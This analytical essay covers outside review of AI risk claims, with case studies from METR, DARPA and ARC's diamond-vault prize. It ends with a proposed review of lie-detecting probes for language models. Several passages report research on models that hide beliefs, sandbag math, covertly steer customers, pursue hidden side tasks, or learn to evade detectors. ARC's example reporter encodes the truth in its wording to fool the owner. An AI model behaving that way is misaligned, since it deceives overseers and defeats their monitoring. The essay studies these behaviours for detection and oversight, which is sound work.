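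In September, Ajeya Cotra of METR argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI, and that companies' claims about this risk are often too vague to verify. Evaluators therefore have to make difficult scientific judgments, which outside scientists should be able to examine. Publishing the evidence also lets readers tell whether an investigation was careful, which they couldn't do if METR published only a verdict.

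Cotra thinks METR got fairly close to this ideal when it investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, though it didn't publish its prompts or code. The November assessment fell well short of Cotra's standard, mostly for reasons outside METR's control.

### Who chooses, pays and can silence the reviewer

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR probably depends on AI companies more for access than for money. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it shouldn't need fees from the companies it evaluates, but it still needs their permission to see anything private.

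The most hostile assessment of METR's independence is SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), subtitled "No." Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that financial auditors would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

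The argument about revocable authority is the stronger one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement.

The argument about friendliness that SE Gyges made in September looks weaker now. METR has since called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, and Anthropic let it publish that sentence when it could have vetoed it. But METR has not yet disagreed with an overall conclusion in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so outsiders can't know what it would have written if it had. A veto's harm is also hidden, because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks. Even an unused veto might make reviewers more cautious about what they write.

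### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also affect a review through its employees, because evaluators learn a lot by talking to them. On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization.

OpenAI says the three broke its rules. In its first statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the company said its investigation found that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it repeated that they had violated clear policies and called this a breach of trust. It said the firings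 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust".

The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further explanation. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in a letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also warned that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

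Both accounts could be partly true. A company can welcome an outside investigation and still have good reasons to control what its staff send to the investigators. Evaluators are targets for theft, and METR disclosed two security incidents this year, though it believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But a company can also use a rule about handling information as a pretext to punish someone who told an evaluator something embarrassing.

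OpenAI didn't explain what the researchers had shared or which procedure they should have followed. Its remaining staff therefore can't tell from its public statements how much they may safely tell an evaluator, and some will probably say less.

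## Replacing one verdict with a series of agreed tests

METR's reviewers had to rely heavily on their own judgment. Another approach is to decide before a review what would count as success and then check for it. DARPA is trying this on a very large scale with quantum computers. Two smaller organizations tried it with prizes, one for preserving brains and one for a problem in AI alignment. Their judges still had to use judgment, but everyone knew the criteria beforehand.

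### A useful quantum computer by 2033

Quantum computers calculate with qubits, which are delicate physical systems such as single atoms or superconducting circuits. These computers could be much faster than ordinary ones at some tasks, such as simulating molecules. But qubits make errors so often that a large quantum computer would have to be fault-tolerant, meaning that it can correct errors as it runs.

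In July 2024 DARPA launched the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether anyone can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. DARPA counts a machine as useful if the value of its computations exceeds its cost. In DARPA's *Moving Quantum Computing from Hype to Prototype* (2024), program manager Joe Altepeter said reviewers would start by telling each company, "We're pretty sure whatever you're doing is not going to work." This puts the burden of proof on the companies, whereas the SENS Challenge put it on the critics.

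The initiative grew out of two earlier programs. One studied relevance, or what people could do with a working quantum computer if it "magically appeared", and the other studied whether anyone could build one. DARPA now examines each company in three stages, described in its latest call for applicants, *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026).

| Stage | Expected length | What reviewers examine | Most a company can receive |
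|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | Whether the design is plausible | $1 million |
| B | About 12 months | The research plan, its risks, and the prototypes needed to reduce them | $15 million |
| C | About 36 months | Components, prototypes and the final design | $300 million |

In Stage A, a company describes its whole machine in a report, and reviewers grade the report item by item. *The Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (Stoutimore, 2025) lists 50 items, covering the machine's parts, how it would work and how the company manages its research. The five grades run from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". Reviewers consider both whether the design is good and whether the company has supplied enough data, so they can tell a bad design from one they don't know enough about.

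At the end of the stage, the reviewers present their understanding of the design to the company. This takes little effort and can catch misreadings.

But DARPA hasn't fixed everything in advance. Stoutimore's slides don't specify which grades a company needs for promotion, and the call leaves that decision to the government's discretion. The 1997 laser fusion committee used similar discretion when it waived a milestone that Livermore had missed.

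### Who the reviewers are and what they see

The first two companies, Microsoft and PsiQuantum, came from one of the earlier programs. According to DARPA (2025), more than 50 experts had examined their designs and plans, starting in early 2023. By July 2025 the review team had 293 experts, whose combined time equaled 137.5 full-time jobs. The team has grown since then, and the Georgia Tech Research Institute, or GTRI (2026), reported in April that its own team of 40 was working with more than 400 other experts, many of them from national laboratories.

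Craig Clark, who leads the Georgia Tech team, said that probably more than half of the people on the program aren't quantum experts. They assess things like power supplies, cooling and supply chains. This helps with the shortage of independent experts, though physicists still have to judge the qubits. A third group of reviewers estimates what the finished machine would be worth.

The reviewers see confidential designs, and in Stage C they test hardware. In answers to applicants' questions, DARPA says the reviewers must follow strict rules on conflicts of interest and data protection. It also says that an organization paid to evaluate the companies may be barred from entering as an applicant.

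The public learns much less. DARPA plans to share positive results with other US government agencies, but publicly it mostly just announces which companies have advanced. *We all want Quantum Benchmarks*, a newsletter post from 2026, complains that DARPA gave no public reasons for its cuts. A company's absence from the public list is also hard to interpret, because DARPA removes companies when they finish a stage and puts them back only once they have a contract for the next one.

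### How many companies advanced

In April 2025, DARPA (2025) announced that it had chosen 18 companies for Stage A, and it eventually named 16 of them. Eleven of the 16 entered Stage B that November, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection* (2025). Other quantum companies had bought two of the remaining five. The other three were Alice & Bob, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Rigetti.

Leaving out the two acquired companies, 11 of 14 advanced, or 79%. With a pass rate this high, a pass is only weak evidence that a company will succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of such companies are on course to build a useful machine by 2033. Even if all of these passed, so did about 76% of the others. The likelihood ratio of a pass is then at most 1/0.76, or about 1.3, so passing would raise a company's chance from 10% to at most about 13%. This isn't necessarily a fault in Stage A, which is meant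 as a quick plausibility check before DARPA spends large sums.

Stage C is harder to reach. In October 2026 DARPA promoted four of the 11 companies to it: Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ. Microsoft and PsiQuantum were already there. The other seven were still in Stage B, so they hadn't necessarily failed. Google and the French company Quandela, which joined after the original group, were in Stage A. The four promotions came with about $200 million in new funding, according to *Department of War Announces $350 Million in Quantum Computing Initiatives* (2026).

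DARPA has become more optimistic since 2024. It now estimates that at least one company will more likely than not build a useful quantum computer by 2033. Micah Stoutimore, who now manages the program, said "we increasingly expect" this to happen, as Stanciuc (2026), in *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer*, reported. People will be able to check this forecast in seven years, but it says less about any particular company than it seems to. If each of the six companies in Stage C has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is

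$$1-(1-p)^6$$

This passes 50% when *p* is only about 11%. DARPA could be right to be optimistic about the field even if each of these companies will probably fail.

DARPA reasons that different companies face different obstacles, so they won't all fail for the same reason. This is plausible for hardware, but all the companies also need somebody to have a use for a quantum computer that is worth the cost. According to DARPA's own call, nobody has completed a rigorous comparison with the best ordinary methods for most proposed uses. If there is a 30% chance that no such use exists by 2033, each company would need about a 19% chance of building its machine to keep the overall figure above 50%.

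DARPA may also not be fully independent. Altepeter promised in 2024 that his team would "become a strong advocate" for a company's approach if the evidence convinced them. DARPA's parent department has since announced a conditional loan of about $150 million to PsiQuantum. A reviewer who has publicly backed a company may find it harder to fail that company later.

DARPA's Stage C payments can't exceed half of what a company spends each year on developing its machine, so the companies must find at least half of the money themselves. This is less reassuring if other investors are putting money in because DARPA approved, as some may be.

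### Brains under an electron microscope

The Brain Preservation Foundation, led by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, offered a prize for a much more specific achievement, preserving a whole mammal brain so well that someone with an electron microscope could trace the branches of its neurons and see the synapses that connect them. The hope behind the prize is that people could store their brains after death and some future technology could recover their memories and personalities.

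A team led by Robert McIntyre at the company 21st Century Medicine won the prize for small mammals in 2016 with a rabbit brain, and the $80,000 prize for large mammals in 2018 with a pig brain. The researchers pumped glutaraldehyde, a chemical that locks proteins in place, through the blood vessels of anesthetized animals. They then added a high concentration of antifreeze and cooled the brains to about −135°C, and the brains solidified without forming damaging ice crystals. After the brains were rewarmed, the judges examined samples from different regions and found the structure well preserved. The judges of the rabbit brain were Hayworth himself and Sebastian Seung of Princeton, who studies how neurons are wired together.

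The result was clear because other neuroscientists could look at the images and see whether the membranes and synapses were intact. Nobody had to guess what future scientists might invent, which Bodner, Bar-Hillel and Lighthill got wrong.

But the prize didn't show that anyone could be revived. Glutaraldehyde kills cells, so these brains will never work again as living tissue. Revival would require scanning the structure and simulating it, and nobody knows whether the structure contains enough information for that. Electron microscope images show where a synapse is and roughly how large it is, but they don't show many of the molecules that affect how it behaves. In a survey of 312 neuroscientists that Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues published in 2025, the median estimate was about a 40% chance that a preserved brain's structure could, in theory, be enough for a successful simulation.

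The judges also couldn't test whether a brain would stay preserved for a century. There is a good argument that it would, because chemical reactions nearly stop at such low temperatures. The animals were alive when the procedure began, while a person who dies in a hospital may go without blood flow to the brain for some time before anyone can start it.

### Looking for a counterexample

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, offered prizes for a way to get an AI system to report what it knows. Its founder, Paul Christiano, had advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI. ARC's standard example was an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The owner watches through a camera, and the AI can predict what the camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the owner sees nothing wrong, but the AI may have worked out that the diamond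 is gone.

The owner could train a "reporter", an extra part of the AI that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. To train it, the owner needs cases where people know the right answer. On these cases, a reporter that answers from the AI's own information would do just as well as one that predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. The two disagree only when the person is fooled, and by definition the owner has no correct answers for those cases.

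Entrants proposed training methods, and ARC looked for a counterexample, meaning a consistent story, however unlikely, in which the method produces the wrong reporter. ARC wanted a method that would work in the worst case because it hoped people could trust such a method with systems much more capable than today's.

One kind of proposal was to reward the reporter for helping a second AI predict other things, such as whether a scale under the diamond will register any weight. The second AI sees only what the owner sees. A reporter that only repeats what the owner would believe tells it nothing new, so the honest reporter should earn more reward. The counterexample is a reporter that falsely reassures the owner but hides the truth in its choice of words. It might say "yes" when the diamond is there and "yes, it is" when the diamond is gone. The second AI can learn this code and make good predictions,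 but the owner is still fooled.

ARC received 197 proposals. It gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the maximum prize of $50,000. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, though some contained ideas new to it. ARC gave prizes to proposals it thought were useful contributions, and they did not have to solve the problem.

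ARC's format avoided much of the trouble with inconclusive verdicts. Once somebody describes the reporter that hides the truth in its wording, anyone, including the person who proposed the method, can check that it would earn the reward, and nobody has to build the vault to check this. This works only because the claim was that the method always works, which a single exception can refute.

### Passing the test and missing the goal

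Quantum companies already had many tests before DARPA became involved. According to *We all want Quantum Benchmarks*, IBM introduced the Quantum Volume measure in 2019, then moved on to other measures after competitors began setting the records. IonQ designed its own measure, on which its machines lead. A company can improve such a score every year with a design that could never be scaled up into a useful machine, for example because the wiring would become unmanageable.

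DARPA tried to prevent this by refusing to track small improvements in existing machines. Its reviewers start from the finished computer and check whether the company has a credible way to build it. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) 2026 Announcement* (2025) states this policy. Altepeter said reviewers wanted to know whether companies could "go the distance — not just meet next year's milestones".

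The final criterion, value greater than cost, is almost the same as the goal, but it is easy to replace with a more convenient one. IBM (2026) described Stage C as a test of whether a company can build a fault-tolerant quantum computer. A fault-tolerant machine that cost $1 billion and did $300 million worth of useful work would pass that test and fail DARPA's. DARPA measures value in dollars and has its own reviewers estimate it, which should help, but it also expects each company to explain how its machine's value should be calculated. A company could make generous assumptions about what customers will pay, or compare its machine with an outdated conventional method.

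The Brain Preservation Prize had a larger gap between test and goal. It tested whether the brain's connections were preserved, which is probably necessary for recovering memories, so badly damaged connections would have been strong evidence against the method. A pass is weaker evidence, because the structure could look perfect and still lack something essential. The designers reduced the gap by requiring good preservation throughout the brain, so that a team couldn't pass by showing the judges one well-preserved slice. They couldn't close it, because nobody can yet read a memory from a preserved brain.

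ARC's test was too strict. A training method might fail it despite working on every AI system that anyone ever builds, because the judges thought of a strange system on which it wouldn't work. A counterexample is therefore weak evidence that a method is useless in practice. Passing would have been more impressive, but it would have shown only that ARC's researchers, who had also set the problem, couldn't think of a counterexample. A more capable AI might still find one.

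## A procedure for reviewing an alignment agenda

Agreed tests work well when people can say exactly what success would look like. Few alignment agendas are that specific, so outside reviews of them still have to rely on people's judgment, preferably through a process that ends with a test. Most published proposals for better review in the field concern single papers and posts, but several of their ideas also apply to agendas.

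### What people have proposed

In the comments on the LessWrong post *Review AI alignment posts*, one person suggested splitting each review into two parts, one on whether the work was worth doing and one on its details. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah doubted that reviews would help much. He expected reviewers to repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing, but he would find comments on the details more useful. He also thought they would have to reason better than the authors. Someone replied that reviewers only need to make different mistakes from the authors. Shah accepted this but still didn't expect them to catch much.

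Shah already gave some authors private feedback. He estimated that making it public would take maybe ten times as much work, because he would have to write for people with very different backgrounds and would hold himself to a higher standard. A procedure that makes every reviewer publish a polished essay would waste a lot of reviewers' scarce time.

The new Alignment Journal plans to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 each, or about $3,000 per paper. One reviewer of each accepted paper will write a public "reviewer abstract" on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and caveats. When the organizers tried this at a conference, they worried that authors and reviewers would quarrel over the wording, but there was very little conflict. But the journal rejects most essays that set out an agenda unless they also make a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

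Payment doesn't guarantee useful reviews. A commenter on *The case for a journal of AI alignment* who had published several physics papers said the only useful feedback they had ever received from peer review was about a typo. One remedy is to ask reviewers only about one specific crux that takes an hour to assess. Lorenzo Pacchiardi suggested this in notes published by The Unjournal (2026), which commissions public evaluations of research, and also suggested reserving reviewers' time before choosing the papers.

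### The steps

The procedure below takes the two-part review, the payments and the short public summary from these proposals. It takes the other parts from past reviews: written exchanges from the SENS Challenge, authors' predictions from the review of MIRI, separate premises from the reviews of Carlsmith's report, and agreed tests from DARPA. Nobody appears to have tried the whole combination on an alignment agenda.

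1. The authors write down the agenda's goal, the premises it depends on, and the results that would make them stop.
2. The authors and whoever wants the review agree on the charge.
3. The organizers choose different reviewers for three questions: whether the work is technically good, whether success would achieve the goal, and whether results from today's AI systems will transfer to more advanced ones.
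4. The authors predict what the reviewers will say, and both groups predict the results of planned experiments.
5. The reviewers answer alone, question the authors in writing, and then revise their answers.
6. The organizers publish the answers to each question, any dissents, and the experiment that should come next.
7. Everyone agrees on a date for comparing the predictions with what happened.

With two reviewers per question, this might take 180 hours of their time. The figures in the table are guesses.

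| Stage | Hours per reviewer | Six reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the charge | 2 | 12 |
| Reading, predicting and answering alone | 18 | 108 |
| Questioning the authors and revising | 8 | 48 |
| Checking the published summary | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 30 | 180 |

Thirty hours per reviewer is reasonable. Dewey spent about 100 on MIRI's agenda, and in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. At $100 an hour, the reviewers would cost $18,000, which is what the Alignment Journal expects to pay for reviews of six papers. That is a small expense for a program that will employ several people for years, but far too much to review a small grant.

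### Stating the claim: detecting deception

A language model's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Some researchers train probes, which are small classifiers, to tell from these numbers whether a model is saying something it believes to be false. If probes were reliable, developers could use them to find out whether a model that behaves well is hiding a harmful goal.

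*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two goals for this agenda. The "weak hope" is that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several. The "strong hope" is that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has that goal, with at least 95% probability".

Researchers proposing a lie detector have to say whether it is meant to select answers for closer examination or to establish that a particular answer is a lie, because a detector can be good enough for one use and hopeless for the other. Suppose a company checks a million answers, 100 of which are lies, with a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers. It will flag 80 lies and about 10,000 honest answers. The flags are a great help in deciding which answers to examine, but more than 99% of them are false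 alarms.

Take the strong hope as the goal. It depends on at least four premises:

1. Lies that a model learned in training leave a trace in its activations that a probe can detect.
2. Detectors also catch kinds of lies that were absent from their training data.
3. They still work on a model whose training has rewarded it for getting past them.
4. Researchers can measure the error rate well enough to trust it on more capable models.

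The researchers might agree to give up the strong hope, but not the weak one, if detectors still miss most unfamiliar lies at the end of 2028. It would then be sensible to ask the panel for a probability on each premise, so that the burden of proof can't decide the result the way it did for SENS.

This is relatively easy for deception detection because the work is mostly experimental. Outsiders have much more trouble with early theoretical work, whose authors may not yet know what their premises are. The authors could teach the reviewers for a day, and the reviewers could write out the argument in their own words for the authors to correct. That might add ten hours each, or 60 in all. It would catch misreadings but might not produce understanding, as Dewey found with MIRI's research. It also wouldn't settle Yudkowsky's worry that important results look too simple to impress anyone. Reviewers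 should therefore be free to answer "I can't judge this", because readers learn more from that than from a made-up probability.

### Choosing the reviewers

The technical reviewers should include someone who can rerun the code. Cooney and colleagues repeated an influential 2025 study that reported that probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. They found a mistake in the released code for setting the detector's threshold, which nobody could have found by reading the paper. The corrected detection rate was 73.2%. Rerunning the main result might take one reviewer 40 more hours, but for an experimental agenda that is probably the best use of the time.

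The relevance reviewers have to consider whether a perfect lie detector would be enough. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model with a harmful goal that even an honest model wouldn't be aware enough of to report. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues add in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (2026) that a model can conceal a great deal without saying anything false. These reviewers don't need to know how to train a probe, so someone who monitors AI agents for a living might be a good choice.

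For the question about more advanced systems, one reviewer could come from outside AI, such as someone who studies deception in animals. That person would have relevant experience and no stake in probes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) use research on animals to separate reflexes from plans. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by reflex, without planning to as a bluffing poker player does. They think the most dangerous AI deception would be like the poker player's, while many of the examples researchers use for testing may be more like the opossum's.

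An obvious objection is that too few people are qualified and most of them have conflicts of interest. Coefficient Giving funded one of the most favorable recent studies of probes, so it wouldn't be a neutral organizer. That study also used models that Cooney's team had trained. The organizers can send written questions to specialists with conflicts without letting them decide the panel's answers. If ten specialists each answered one narrow question, as Pacchiardi suggested, this would add only about ten hours of work. The Alignment Journal expects government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute to forbid payment, so some of the best-placed critics may be unable to accept it.

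This doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to judge whether the specialists' answers make sense. But people with a stake can be good critics. Chughtai, for example, co-wrote both the 2025 study that Cooney's team corrected and the paper on why such detectors are hard to test.

### What the reviewers would find

The evidence on the first premise changed considerably in 2026. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something. One believed that the user was female and used feminine word endings when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The team kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. Three detectors that didn't read this reasoning had a median balanced accuracy (the average of their success rates on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85 on models instructed to lie. On the models trained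 to lie, they scored 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing would score 0.50.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on up to 152,980 conversations. Some probes read many words at once and many layers of the model, and Cooney and colleagues had recommended using several layers. Hollinsworth's team tested seven of the institute's models and one of its own. They reported AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last.

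The improvement is smaller than it looks. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Cooney's three detectors had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.75. The one that scored 0.75 had a balanced accuracy of only 0.52, because a threshold set on ordinary conversations didn't suit the new ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried asking each model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This simple method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their probe. So the models probably carry some trace of these lies, but it is less clear that finding it requires a probe.

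The model with the 0.63 score had learned to do badly at math on purpose. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that it may not have believed it had this goal when they asked, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behavior, which is some evidence for their view. But researchers could use the same argument to excuse any failure of any detector. They should therefore have to state before a test which models count as lying.

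The second premise, that detectors will catch unfamiliar lies, is the most disputed. Almost all the false statements in Hollinsworth's training data can be recognized as false from the conversation or because they contradict a well-known fact. The probes nevertheless worked on Chinese models' false answers about politically sensitive subjects, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. They also caught agents secretly working on a task the user hadn't requested. On one set of these tasks, they scored 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On another set, however, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid too many false alarms, and a company may not know what to ask about.

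Other teams had less success. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to report their own lies, which raised the models' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies they had practiced on, but only to 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. This is indirect evidence about probes because the team retrained the models. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the best general probe improved the average AUROC across ten datasets by only 0.032, from 0.689. Choosing the best probe for each dataset improved it by 0.108, but they made those choices after seeing the results. Their main experiments used a fairly small model.

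A model can also lie in one role and not in another. Hollinsworth's team trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. When the instructions said the user was a business customer, the probe separated false denials from honest ones almost perfectly. When they said the user was on the free plan, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials, so a developer who tested only the free version would have found almost nothing. The team suggests that in this role the model "believes" it has no hidden goal.

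There is much less evidence on the third premise. *Avoiding AI Deception*, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, found that training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest if the detector catches most lies and the training doesn't change the model too much. Under other conditions, the model learned to evade the detector. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any models against their detectors but consider doing so an important next step.

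The fourth premise may be the hardest to establish. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini model that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. They concluded that Gemini may have believed this, so its claim to be Qwen might not have been a lie. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels after checking them more carefully. Cooney and colleagues also point out a circular problem. To show that a model is lying, testers need some other way to detect the lie, so they can't test a detector on lies that leave no other evidence, which may be the lies that matter most.

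### Which experiment would separate two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers have read all this. Reviewer A is impressed by how well the newest probes work on unfamiliar material. Reviewer B thinks most detectors learn the surface features of particular datasets. Each gives a probability for every premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. The probabilities are invented.

| Premise | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
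|---|---|---|
| 1. Trained lies leave a trace | 95% | 90% |
| 2. Detectors catch unfamiliar lies | 80% | 20% |
| 3. They survive training pressure | 50% | 40% |
| 4. Researchers can measure the error rate | 50% | 50% |
| All four | 19% | 3.6% |

They are about 15 percentage points apart. Suppose the organizers can pay for a test of either premise 2 or premise 3, and that each test gives the right answer 90% of the time. Reviewer A then expects detectors to pass the test on unfamiliar lies with probability

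$$0.8\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.1=0.74$$

and Reviewer B expects them to pass with probability 0.26. If they do pass, Reviewer A's probability for premise 2 rises to 0.72/0.74, or 97%, and Reviewer B's rises to 0.18/0.26, or 69%. The next table gives the distance between their totals after each possible result, if they leave their other answers alone.

| Test | A expects a pass | B expects a pass | Gap after a pass | Gap after a failure |
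|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar lies | 74% | 26% | 11 points | 7 points |
| Training pressure | 50% | 42% | 26 points | 3 points |

The test on unfamiliar lies is better for deciding between the two reviewers' views, because the reviewers predict opposite results and either result would bring them closer to agreement. If detectors passed the test of training pressure, the reviewers would disagree more than they did at the start, because Reviewer B would still doubt premise 2.

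Reviewer A would nevertheless learn more from the test of training pressure, which would change A's total from 19% to either 34% or 4%. The other test would change it to either 23% or 7%. A funder who largely agrees with Reviewer A might therefore prefer to pay for the test of training pressure, even though it would do less to settle the reviewers' disagreement.

Real disagreements are harder to settle, because people usually differ on many premises at once. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, participants spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would bring the concerned and skeptical groups closer to agreement. The researchers expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap. The median estimate of the risk of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and barely moved from 0.1% among the skeptics. The method seems more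 likely to work on a narrow agenda than on a question as broad as the future of humanity, but even then a single experiment is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

### Keeping the test honest

Researchers who know what reviewers reward will write for the reviewers. They may list only the premises they can defend, predict only safe results, or tune a detector until it passes. The July 2026 contest Aletheia's Quest suggests a way to limit such tuning. Nineteen teams entered lie detectors, and the organizers withheld the data for the final ranking. EleutherAI, a research group that led for most of the month, reports that one of the two practice datasets was nearly useless for ranking, because a simple method supplied by the organizers already had an average AUROC of 0.96 on it. It also reports that one early leader turned out to have used a stronger AI judge than the rules allowed. As the practice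 scores approached their ceiling, EleutherAI found them less useful for choosing between methods and collected 28 sets of test cases of its own.

For the test on unfamiliar lies, the detector's builders should fix its threshold before handing it over. A separate team should then train new models to lie in ways the builders haven't seen. The detector might pass if it catches at least 80% of the lies and wrongly flags no more than 1% of honest answers. The separate team might need 100 hours, in addition to the reviewers' time. The relevance reviewers should be able to add premises, to keep authors from leaving out awkward ones.

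None of this would stop researchers from abandoning strange ideas they expect reviewers to dislike. A detector can also pass every test people know how to build and still miss lies nobody thought of.

### Publishing the answers and looking back

In the example, the published summary would report that both reviewers expect trained lies to leave a trace, that they disagree sharply about unfamiliar lies, and that a specific test should come next. It would give no overall verdict, because an average of 19% and 3.6% would describe neither reviewer's opinion.

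Some evidence will be private. Hollinsworth and colleagues released their dataset and probes, but the most capable models belong to companies that don't let outsiders read the models' activations. One reviewer could spend perhaps 20 hours examining such material under a confidentiality agreement, then publish their probabilities from before and after seeing it. Readers would then know how much the private evidence changed the reviewer's probabilities, and in which direction. They still couldn't check the evidence themselves, and a company could refuse access.

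AI may also move faster than the panel. Only four months separated Cooney's study from Hollinsworth's, so a panel that started work in June 2026 could have been out of date by the time it reported in October. If the organizers reserve the reviewers' time in advance, they can ask them to revise only the affected premise when an important result appears. At three hours per reviewer, each update would take 18 hours. AI tools can save time on checking details. According to the Alignment Journal, the reviewing service Refine.ink costs $30 to $50 per paper and takes about half an hour. AI tools are less reliable for judging relevance, since the models tested in TASTE were poor at choosing between safety proposals. A human panel could not keep up if AI systems began producing a major result every week.

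The look-back date should be soon enough that people still care, perhaps 18 months later. By then the test on unfamiliar lies should have a result, which would show whether 74% or 26% was the better forecast. A single result can't show who has better judgment, but a funder that kept these records for 20 agendas would begin to have the validation data that research panels have always lacked.

### Funding several agendas and skipping the verdict

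With these additions, the review would take about 430 hours, or nearly three months of full-time work by one good researcher. A funder might reasonably prefer to have that person do research instead. Reviewers are better at recognizing weak work than at ranking good work, so the funder could reject the weak agendas quickly, pay for several good ones and wait for results. The UK AI Security Institute does something like this in its Alignment Project. It lists many subfields in varying detail, warns applicants not to treat the amount of detail as a sign of importance, and welcomes projects outside the list that address its questions.

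This argument is strong while agendas are small. Unusual ideas are also safer when nobody has to persuade a panel that theirs is the best. Researchers can also compare rival methods on the same test. The Aletheia's Quest contest ranked detectors that could use a model's internals separately from those that couldn't, and EleutherAI's best scores in the two rankings were close, at 0.945 and 0.926. That comparison is probably better evidence about the value of reading activations than a panel's opinion would have been.

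But the argument gets weaker as agendas get more expensive. A funder can support ten groups at $500,000 a year, but probably not ten at $50 million. Spreading the money also doesn't help a company decide whether to trust a lie detector on its next model. For that, the company needs to know whether premises 2 and 3 are true.

A funder could combine the two approaches by asking every group for its premises, its stopping conditions and a few dated predictions, which would take almost no reviewer time. It could save the full review for when a group asks for much more money or a company is about to rely on a method.
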